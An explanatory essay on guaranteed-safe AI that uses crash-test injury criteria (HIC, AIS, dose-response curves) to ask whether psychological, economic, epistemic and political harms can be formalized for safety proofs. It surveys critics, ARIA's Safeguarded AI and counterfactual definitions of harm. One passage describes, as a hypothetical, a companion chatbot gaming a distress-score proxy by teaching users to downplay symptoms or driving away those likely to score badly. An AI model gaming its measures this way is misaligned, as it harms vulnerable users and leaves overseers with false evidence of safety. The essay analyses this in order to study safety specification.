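# Whether psychological, economic, epistemic and political harms can be formalized as bodily injury has been

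## How bodily injury became measurable, and what a safety proof needs

Engineers can estimate how likely a given blow to the head is to cause a serious injury. It is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for harm to a person's mind, income, beliefs or political rights. This matters to some AI researchers who want to prove that AI systems are safe.

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. A proof about harm needs a mathematical definition of harm. Bodily injury is the clearest case where one exists, and much of that definition came from efforts to make cars safer. The researchers who developed it had four ingredients: an exposure they could measure, such as the acceleration of a head; tests that other laboratories could repeat; a scale for grading outcomes; and a dose-response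 curve, which gives the probability of an outcome for each amount of exposure.

### Head injury in a car crash

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety, and its crash tests use dummies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* accordingly frames its crash requirements as limits on the forces and accelerations that instruments record on a dummy. For the head, a formula called the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) boils the whole recording down to one number:

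HIC = the maximum, over all start times t₁ and end times t₂, of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is measured in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds. A computer searches the recording for the stretch that gives the highest value. In the current version, HIC15, that stretch can last at most 15 milliseconds. The exponent gives acceleration more weight than duration. A head that slows at a steady 74 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 700, and one that slows at 37 g for the same time scores about 124.

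The formula descends from the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, which *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint*, a NHTSA report by Eppinger, Sun and colleagues (1999), traces back to the 1950s. Researchers struck the heads of cadavers and recorded how hard and how long a blow had to be before the skull broke. They wanted to measure brain injury, but concussion leaves few signs in a dead brain. They used skull fracture as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm itself, because about 80 percent of concussion patients also had a linear skull fracture.

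No single kind of test subject was good enough. Volunteers are alive, but researchers can only expose them to blows too weak to injure, and most were young military personnel or otherwise not average adults. Researchers can injure cadavers, but cadavers have no muscle tension or blood pressure, and their tissue decays. Animals are alive, but their bodies differ from ours in size and shape. Reconstructions of real crashes involve real injuries, but the investigator has to estimate the forces. Eppinger and colleagues describe the final step as a judgment that combines all this evidence.

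Crash-test dummies cannot be injured, but they are useful because they give nearly the same reading every time. The Code of Federal Regulations sets requirements to keep those readings consistent. Under *49 C.F.R. § 572.112*, which covers a side-impact dummy, a technician drops the head 200 millimeters onto a steel plate of fixed thickness and smoothness. The peak acceleration must fall between 120 and 150 g, and the technician must wait at least two hours before dropping the same head again. *49 C.F.R. Subpart E—Hybrid III Test Dummy* requires the Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal crashes, to meet its specification both before and after the crash test.

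The outcome scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), comes from doctors. It was first published in 1969 and belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). AAAM's *General AIS FAQs* describes it as a coding system based on anatomy that rates the severity of each individual injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). For the head, *Predictive Accuracy of Glasgow Coma Scale and Pupillary Data* (2026) lists a mild concussion without loss of consciousness as 1, a brief loss of consciousness as 2, larger bleeding inside the skull as 3, massive bleeding that pushes the brain out of place as 5, and an injury nobody survives as 6.

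To draw the curve, researchers take the measurement and autopsy from each test and reduce the injury grade to a yes or no, such as whether it was AIS 3 or worse. They then find the curve that makes the observed results most likely. Eppinger and colleagues point out that researchers pick dose levels in drug studies the same way. The head data came from 54 impacts, with HIC values from 175 to 3,400. The lowest HIC with a skull fracture was 450, and the highest without one was 2,351. Some skulls broke between those values and others didn't, so the result has to be a probability rather than a threshold.

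In 1993 E. Hertz tried three shapes of curve on these data, and a lognormal one fitted best. It gave the risk of a skull fracture, AIS 2 or worse. For its economic assessment of advanced air bags, NHTSA used real-world data on how often brain injuries of each severity occur to extend the curve to AIS 3. It later chose the extended curve for its star ratings of new cars, which deal with serious injuries. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives the result:

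P(AIS 3 or worse) = Φ((ln HIC15 − 7.45231) / 0.73998)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the center. The limit for an adult dummy is 700, and the logarithm of 700 is 6.551. Subtracting 7.452 leaves −0.901, and dividing by 0.740 gives −1.218. Φ at that point is about 0.11, so a head that just meets the limit has about an 11 percent risk of a serious injury. The same calculation for other values shows how steep the curve is.

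| HIC15 | Risk of an AIS 3 or worse head injury |
|---|---|
| 184 | 0.13% |
| 350 | 1.6% |
| 700 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 1,724 | 50% |

The first row comes from a February 2023 crash test, in which a laboratory in Buffalo, New York, drove an Audi Q7 into a rigid barrier at 56 kilometers an hour for NHTSA. The passenger dummy scored 184 and the driver dummy 133, which puts the driver's risk at about 0.03 percent.

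### Where the injury precedent is weaker than it looks

The six grades of the AIS form an ordinal scale, which ranks injuries without measuring how far apart the ranks are. *The injury severity score* (Dehouche, 2022) raises this objection to the hospital practice of squaring AIS grades and adding them up, a kind of arithmetic that recurs with scales for other harms. The grades also mean different things in different parts of the body. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* (Rau, Wu and colleagues, 2017) examined eight years of records at a trauma center in Taiwan. Among patients with a grade 4 injury, the odds of dying were 8.4 times as high for an injured limb as for an injured head or neck, after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. At grade 3, the odds were lower for limb injuries, about 0.3 times those for head and neck injuries. The numbers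 of deaths behind such ratios can be small, and the confidence interval for the 8.4 runs from 2.8 to 25. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a grade 4 injury is equally severe wherever it occurs.

Part of the explanation is that experts assigned the grades. AAAM's *About AIS* calls the scale "consensus derived", and Rau and colleagues note that when experts graded its 1,322 injuries, deriving each severity from data was not feasible. The scale also covers only anatomical injuries, so a driver who leaves a crash physically unhurt but never dares to drive again has no injury to code.

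The curve is based on only 54 impacts, all on cadavers, and uses skull damage as a proxy for brain damage. There is very little data on children, so NHTSA's researchers scaled the adult numbers down using head length and tendon strength. A chest curve for side impacts gave a positive risk of injury at zero millimeters of rib deflection, and NHTSA replaced it after a reanalysis of the same data.

A better check is to compare the curves with real crashes. *Comparison of HIC and BrIC head injury risk* does this for frontal crash tests by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In comparable crashes on the road, between 1.3 and 5 percent of cases involved an AIS 3 or worse head injury. The HIC curve gave risks from 0 to 22 percent for the tests, which is roughly consistent with the road data. The curve for BrIC, a newer criterion based on head rotation, gave 3 to 85 percent. Both are published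 curves for the same organ, and without the road data nobody would have known which one was badly off.

Setting the legal limit is a separate step, because no experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable. Eppinger and colleagues describe how NHTSA chose its limits. In 1986 the agency considered shortening the HIC's time window to 15 or 17 milliseconds while keeping the limit of 1,000. The share of tests that failed would have dropped from 46 to 35 percent, and the agency rejected the change partly for that reason. It chose a 36-millisecond window instead. In 1999 it proposed the shorter window again, with a limit of 700, after finding that the old and new rules gave the same result in 278 of 295 crash tests. The scaling method produced a limit of 723 for a six-year-old, but the agency lowered it to 700 because it did not think it prudent to set a higher limit for a child than for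 an adult.

A car can meet such limits and still be dangerous. To rate a whole vehicle, NHTSA treats the risks of injury to the head, neck, chest and thigh as independent. It multiplies the four chances of escaping injury and subtracts the product from one, so four risks of 11 percent combine to about 37 percent. NHTSA calculated that a car that cleared the legal limits for frontal crashes with a 20 percent margin would have a combined risk of 52.1 percent in the agency's rating test. The average for new cars was then about 15 percent.

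Car safety also has a formal but narrow definition of harm. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electronic systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to persons. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that this misses much of what goes wrong with robotaxis. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases in which the vehicles got in the way of emergency crews, for example by stopping in a street. Nobody could show that any of these had hurt a person. The standard's definitions make it difficult to say what the loss was, though delaying a fire engine is plainly bad.

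UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" instead and adds damage to property, the environment and animals, but the losses it names are still physical.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach its name and defined its three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states with their probabilities, or a set of candidate probabilities where the modelers do not know the right ones. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier is the procedure that proves or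 bounds how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a range that people have declared permissible. Dalrymple and colleagues say this range should ideally be chosen by collective deliberation, which would give it the same standing as the 700 in the crash rules.

A safety proof that is relative to a world model can fail in the real world if the model is wrong. If the modelers think their model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees real-world safety with a probability of only about 37 percent (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). One protection is conservative over-approximation, which means using a model that allows every outcome that can really occur and some that can't, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in fact. A model of a street might let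 each pedestrian step in any direction at any speed up to a sprint, so the modeler needs no theory of what pedestrians want. It is disputed whether anyone can build adequate models for AI systems that act in the world at large.

To be of use in such a proof, a harm has to fit a statement of this form:

P(H > h) ≤ p

In words, the probability that the harm H exceeds the level h is at most p. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which limits how often per year events of a given size may happen. The curve amounts to a list of pairs of h and p, with, say, a fairly high p for bruises and a very low one for deaths.

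Head injury can be measured in the way a safety proof needs. Engineers might want to prove that when a household robot bumps into someone's head, the chance of an AIS 3 or worse injury is at most 1 percent. If we assume that an injury curve from car crashes also applies to robots, a 1 percent risk corresponds to a HIC of about 308. HIC is calculated from acceleration, an ordinary physical quantity that the world model predicts. If the verifier proves that no contact in the model exceeds 308, the engineers have proved the 1 percent bound. If it can prove this for only 99.9 percent of contacts, they assume that each of the others causes an injury, and the bound rises to about 1.1 percent.

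A safety proof uses all four ingredients. The world model can predict the exposure because it is measurable. The severity scale supplies h, the dose-response curve supplies p, and repeatable tests are the reason to believe the curve. A harm without a dose-response relation might still have a severity scale, which a regulator could use to compare cases after the fact, but a verifier could not calculate the probability of the outcome from what the system does.

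### Four kinds of non-physical harm

Dalrymple and colleagues also list disinformation, unfair automated decisions, mass surveillance and the concentration of economic or political power among the present risks of AI. Harms like these are non-physical in the sense that their cause is not a force, a substance or any other physical insult to the body. Their effects can still be bodily, as when a man stops eating because of what a chatbot told him and ends up in a hospital.

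Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health or functioning, for example when a user's depression deepens over months of conversation with an AI companion.

Economic harm is a loss of income, property or opportunity, as when a lender's automated system wrongly turns down a creditworthy applicant.

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's or a public's beliefs, or to their ability to form beliefs well. For example, a fake video can convince thousands of viewers that a minister said something she never said.

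Political harm is damage to people's rights and institutions of self-government. If a government uses AI to identify everyone at a demonstration, far fewer people may come to the next one.

One event can cause several of these kinds of harm. If the fake video appears on the eve of an election, it does epistemic harm to those who believe it and perhaps political harm to everyone who lives with the result. A candidate for H is also easier to find for some kinds than for others. For the loan applicant, the obvious first guess is the money lost, although calculating it requires working out what would have happened if the bank had said yes. For the video's viewers, a scale would have to account for how many people believed it, how firmly, for how long, and whether the belief changed anything they did.

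## What guaranteed-safe AI claims about harm, and what its critics answer

The 2024 paper that gave guaranteed-safe AI its name contains no injury scale, injury threshold or dose-response curve. Dalrymple and colleagues take their examples of quantified safety from engineering, such as aircraft, nuclear plants and bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers with a better theory have since brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. The paper describes bodily harm in ordinary words, saying that a self-driving car should not physically harm others and that a household robot should work around people without hurting them.

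Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that, given formal definitions of harm and causation, the rule that an AI must never do anything that could plausibly harm a person would become a specification that a verifier can check. They admit that neither definition is easy to produce in general, but add that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular context. Their claim is broader and less definite than an extension of crash research to depression or propaganda, so it would be unfair to accuse them of making that extension.

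### What a specification would have to capture

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
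| 4 | A formula in logic, in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, which take great effort to formalize |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

A limit on the HIC of a household robot's bumps would belong at Level 3, with the specifications engineers already write for controllers, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay inside a safe region. A rule against every kind of harm in every setting would need Level 6 or 7. For non-physical harm, Level 4 looks more practical. An engineer could write in logic that the probability of severe distress must stay below 0.1 percent, and train a neural network to recognize severe distress. The verifier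 could then prove something about what the network will label as distress, but whether that label matches how people feel would have to be tested empirically.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how hard specification can get with a non-physical case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world in which someone follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. An alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. They also call "harm" a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed. For example, a chatbot might talk a user into leaving a secure job, and three years later she is poorer but says she is happier. In an appendix, they sketch a definition that compares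 what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which they call just a starting point.

Vagueness alone doesn't necessarily prevent a harm from being formalized. The line between a grade 2 and a grade 3 head injury is partly a convention, which experts settled by consensus. But those experts had anatomical damage to examine and only had to agree on how to divide it into grades. In the case of the woman who left her job, people disagree about what to examine.

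One way around the problem is to use a proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well under normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The better a system is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be.

Carmakers also optimize for a proxy, since they design cars to score well on HIC, and a car can do better on the test than on the road. But designing for the test does not change how easily a skull breaks. When the proxy is something a person says or does, an AI can act on it directly. A companion chatbot required to keep its users' distress questionnaire scores low could lower the average by comforting users, teaching them to play down their symptoms, or driving away those likely to score badly.

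Dalrymple and colleagues include a partial defense by capping a specification's score at 1. A system that reaches 1 has fully satisfied the specification and gains nothing by driving the questionnaire scores even lower, but it can still reach 1 in the wrong way. The group also sees problems with learning the specification from data. When researchers try to infer people's values from their choices, several different sets of values usually fit the choices equally well, even with unlimited data.

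The world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and readable, because such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists a set of actions each person might take without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the system stays safe for every action in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to combine strong models of some parts of a system, such as its sensors, with much weaker models of the social world.

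### A stronger claim, and two critics

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and another of the paper's authors, makes a stronger claim in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", since no AI can break those laws however clever it becomes. His examples are an AI that hacks nuclear launch codes and one that designs a pandemic. Both have to go through something physical, such as a computer or a DNA synthesizer, where engineers can try to put a lock. It is hard to see what the lock would be for non-physical harm, since no law of physics prevents a sentence from making someone despair.

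Tegmark also proposes a law that would ban artificial general intelligence unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell a drug without figures for how many patients will suffer side effects. This is a much weaker demand than requiring that harm be physically impossible, and it suits non-physical harm better. Companies get their figures by giving people the drug and counting the side effects. A drug that makes 2 percent of patients ill can be legal, though nobody has proved it safe in the sense that Tegmark starts from.

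Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs that about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that splitting the task into a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and part of the world is unknown. He would rather have researchers spend that time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about why it would or wouldn't. His example of the difficulty is a suggestion by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesizers should carry proofs of safety. He replies that deciding whether a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

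Omohundro answered that they had never meant to predict which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. People would still decide what counts as harmful. The same design would work for messages. A company could prove that a telephone service plays only recordings from an approved list, but somebody would still have to judge whether the recordings are harmful. A chatbot has no such list because it writes a new answer every time.

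Nora Ammann, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, gathered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She quotes Andrew Dickson, who argued in 2024 that guarantees will only ever apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He points to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers proved that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land. Dickson would accept rough estimates of failure rates, but he does not expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone.

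With misinformation, for example, a developer cannot know whether a user will keep an answer private, post it online or read it out in a speech, so it is unclear whose beliefs the model should contain. Whether an answer misinforms can also depend on the setting. A genuine photograph of a flood misleads people if someone presents it as a picture of a different flood.

Proponents have since accepted part of this for present systems. Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, though further work may produce practical techniques. For mental health, their priorities include trials with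 a cautious, gradual rollout, as for a new medicine, and monitoring to spot vulnerable users, but not formal proofs.

### Robot arms and messages

Ammann's reply to the critics relies on conservative over-approximation, since a model can be vague and still be right. Her main example is a virus. Predicting how ill it would make someone is hopeless, but to show that it cannot infect humans, researchers would only have to check that none of its proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

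She also answers the complaint that nobody can define safety. In her account, engineers would mark which states of a particular system are acceptable and prove that it never enters the others, without writing down a full theory of harm or of human preferences. In one design, a powerful AI controls the system only while a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety, so the proof has to look only a couple of steps ahead.

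A robot arm is a first test of how well this carries over to people. Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop once its sensors detect someone, and nobody can run faster than 10 meters per second. A person can then cover at most 3 meters before it stops, so if the arm brakes whenever anyone comes within 3 meters of its reach, it will be still when they arrive. This holds whichever way people run and whatever their reasons, and the arm can still work whenever the area is clear. Somebody could run into the stationary arm, so the specification has to limit the arm's motion rather than rule out every injury.

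For each message, the verifier has to consider the worst reaction that its model of a person allows. If the model allows every reaction to every message, the worst case for "good morning" is the same as the worst case for a message urging suicide, so no message can be proved harmless. If the model also allows every reaction to silence, even switching the chatbot off can't be proved harmless. Such a model is sound, because it rules out nothing that can happen, but it is useless, and logicians call the resulting guarantee vacuous.

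The robot arm's worst case is manageable because bodies have a top speed, so distance leaves time to respond. Viruses are limited by having to enter a cell. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how people respond to words, except that they have to read them first. The design with a backup controller has a similar problem. The controller can brake a robot arm, but ending a conversation does not undo what the user has already read.

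To get a useful result, the modeler has to rule out some reactions, or at least cap their probability. Suppose trials had shown that messages of a certain kind set off a serious depressive episode in at most one reader in 100,000. The verifier could add up the risk over 1,000 such messages and prove that it is at most 1 percent. The proof would be valid, but everything in it about psychology would come from the trials, and it would apply only to messages like those tested. A system that searches for the wording that works best on a particular user may soon send messages unlike any in the trials.

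The model itself may also be wrong, and the chance of this grows with every step. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, an error of at most ε at each of n steps leaves a guarantee of (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the guarantee from about 37 percent to about 90 percent. These are lower limits, because a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong.

If every message counts as a step, the modelers would need an ε of about one in 100 million to be 99 percent sure of safety over a million messages. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, establishing a failure rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 million test messages without a failure. The tests also have to resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, which may drive a million miles safely and then meet human drivers who have learned to be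 more aggressive around them. People who talk to a chatbot every day may also change, and the chatbot would cause some of those changes.

Ammann herself sets similar limits on the approach. She does not think it is promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their behavior averages out over a large group. Averaging may help with some economic questions. For example, an electricity company can predict a whole city's demand even though it cannot predict when one household will boil a kettle. Averaging helps less when one AI model talks to millions of people, because a change to the model can push all of them the same way at once and the errors no longer cancel.

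In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He called the claim that anyone can produce non-vacuous over-approximations "risible", and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. Another commenter asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The closest the post comes is a design that lets the AI convey at most one bit per answer.

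The dispute over physical systems is still open, and a working demonstration could settle much of it. There is little left to dispute about conversation, because Ammann's concession covers most of the psychological and epistemic harm that a chatbot could do by talking.

### Where the British program went

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to have advanced AI do useful work in safety-critical fields, with a "gatekeeper" that let through only what came with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that success would persuade others to release powerful AI only in this way.

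In November 2025, ARIA canceled its plan to pay a team to develop specialized AI for the program and put the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

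ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems under AI control and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to its program page, *Safeguarded AI*. One reason was that rapid progress had refuted its earlier hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In the new program thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

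None of this shows that non-physical harm cannot be formalized, and ARIA does not give that as a reason. But the 2026 thesis shows where its director expects formal specifications to work. Ammann's list of possible applications includes operating systems, medical devices, robots among people, electricity grids and vaccine supply chains, but nothing on psychological or political harm. Macroeconomic modeling appears among the scientific uses, where the aim is to make models easier to audit and verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of the economy would not guarantee that an AI system will leave nobody worse off.

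The thesis mentions harm in general terms. A specification could cap the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but someone still has to say which outcomes are harmful. Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The skeptics' doubts about specification are therefore likely to outlast any doubts about whether machines can write the proofs.

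Cybersecurity can also prevent some non-physical harm without defining it. Thieves who break into a bank's computers can cost its customers their savings. If engineers prove that a certain kind of intrusion is impossible, they close off one route to that loss without having to measure the harm. This works when the harm has to pass through a point that engineers can describe exactly, such as a network connection. It doesn't work for a false rumor, which can reach people in too many ways.

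### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

Safety engineers usually estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then judge whether the risk is acceptable, rather than relying on proofs. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, propose extending this practice to psychological harm from AI but not to systemic harm, by which they mean broad damage to communities and institutions, such as discrimination, misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms.

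They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They deliberately set a low threshold, which includes passing frustration as well as serious mental illness, to capture what users experience and not just what a psychiatrist would diagnose. This does not make every system unsafe, since a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. A guarantee of the form P(H > h) ≤ p would therefore depend mostly on the choice of h. Hardly any software would pass if h were set at any frustration at all, and setting it higher would require someone to build a scale of psychological harm.

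Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering, to show how the assessment might work. The unwanted event, abusive output from a chatbot, goes in the middle. The left side lists causes, such as poor monitoring by the developers, and measures that could prevent the event, such as tests by people who try to provoke it. The right side lists the consequences, major and minor psychological harm, and measures to soften them, such as a limit on how much someone can use the chatbot. The diagram is a useful checklist, but it has no probabilities, and its two grades of harm are much less precise than a dose-response curve.

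Some of their evidence is more quantitative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave popular chatbots prompts about extreme thinness, and 23 percent of the prompts drew answers that promoted eating disorders. Other researchers could repeat such a test, and it measures something about exposure, but not how many readers became ill or how much worse a hundred such answers are than one.

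Fearnley and colleagues leave out systemic harm for two reasons. First, systemic harms build up slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so a tester cannot find them by examining a model's outputs. Second, including them would make safety mean avoiding everything bad. The paper quotes the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. Fearnley and colleagues would treat political, economic and cultural harms as questions of ethical AI, a wider category that contains safe AI.

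One objection is that the narrower definition of harm proposed by Fearnley and colleagues leaves out what may be the largest harms. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, whom they cite, argue that making advanced AI safe has to include protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. The UK's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, counted effects on democracy and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Harms that are hard to test for can still be enormous. A regulator that took the narrower definition as a guide to what matters most might give far more attention to chatbots that upset people than to one that helped steal an election. Fearnley and colleagues do not say that systemic harms matter less, and their proposal is sensible as a division of labor.

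Their line also doesn't closely match how hard the harms are to measure. Ammann gives up on formal specification for psychological harm from conversation. Some of the harms they put on the other side of the line are easier to measure. If a bank's automated system turns down equally creditworthy applicants from one group twice as often as those from another, an auditor can find this in the bank's records without asking applicants how they felt, provided the records show who would have repaid.

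## Formal definitions of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Other researchers had fully formalized this comparison by 2022. Their formulas don't refer to force, wounds or anything else physical, so in principle they apply to a depressed chatbot user or a cheated voter as well as to someone with a broken leg.

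### Harm compared with another action

Philosophers call the idea the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a statistical measure. Anyone who uses it has to supply a causal model (equations for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden chance factors), a utility U (a number for how good each outcome is for the person) and a default action to compare with. In the simplest case, if action a led to outcome y, the harm is

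h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have produced y*, given the actual action a and outcome y. The max leaves out cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default, which a matching formula counts as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. To work out who would have lived anyway, the model gives patients three independent hidden traits. Half are robust and would recover untreated, 40 percent resist Treatment 1, and 20 percent have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. Patients on Treatment 1 die only if they resist it and are not robust, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent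 of them. Patients on Treatment 2 die if they are allergic, which is also 20 percent. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the formulas give:

| | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both allergic and robust, who make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of all patients. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points, which equals the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility. A system that only maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, while most doctors would choose the first. Subtracting the harm, multiplied by a chosen factor, from the utility makes the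 system prefer Treatment 1 too.

The formula also works for money. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100 but varies widely. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is heavy enough. One that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the $10 trade once the penalty is large enough.

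Richens and colleagues also try the method on trial data for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Their model predicts how much a given daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 percent and reduced the improvement by only 2 percent. The example has all four ingredients for a psychological outcome, but the exposure is a pill, whose dose can be weighed.

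The treatment example assumes hidden traits that no trial could have revealed. A randomized trial would show 80 percent survival with either treatment and 50 percent without. Those figures are consistent with either treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of patients, because the patients who die on a treatment might all have died without it, or might all have lived. Watson and Beckers (2026) address the general problem in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* and show how further assumptions, such as that no hidden trait makes either outcome certain, narrow such ranges. A verifier could still use the top of the range and report that both treatments may harm up to 20 percent of patients. That is safe to assume, but it loses the distinction between the treatments that the definition was meant to draw.

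### Harm as causing an outcome below a default

Comparing outcomes gives an odd answer when a second cause would have led to the same outcome. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. He would have been dead either way, so by the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this with Halpern's account of causation, which allows an analyst to hold some actual facts fixed while changing others. Hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, remove the heart attack, and he lives. Their definition packs everything that matters to the person into one outcome variable, with a utility for each of its values and a default utility d. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

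1. The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A harm is called strict if it also meets a third condition, that simply switching to the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. In one example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its driver, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

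The default utility separates harm from a failure to help. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip has suffered harm, since a tip is the norm there, while a waiter in a country without that custom has not, even though the causal structure is the same in both cases. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. If the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20 but Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, she has harmed the waiter by $4, not $19. The paper also replaces the single default with a range, so that small changes count as neither harm nor benefit. A chatbot specification could use such a range to ignore passing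 frustration.

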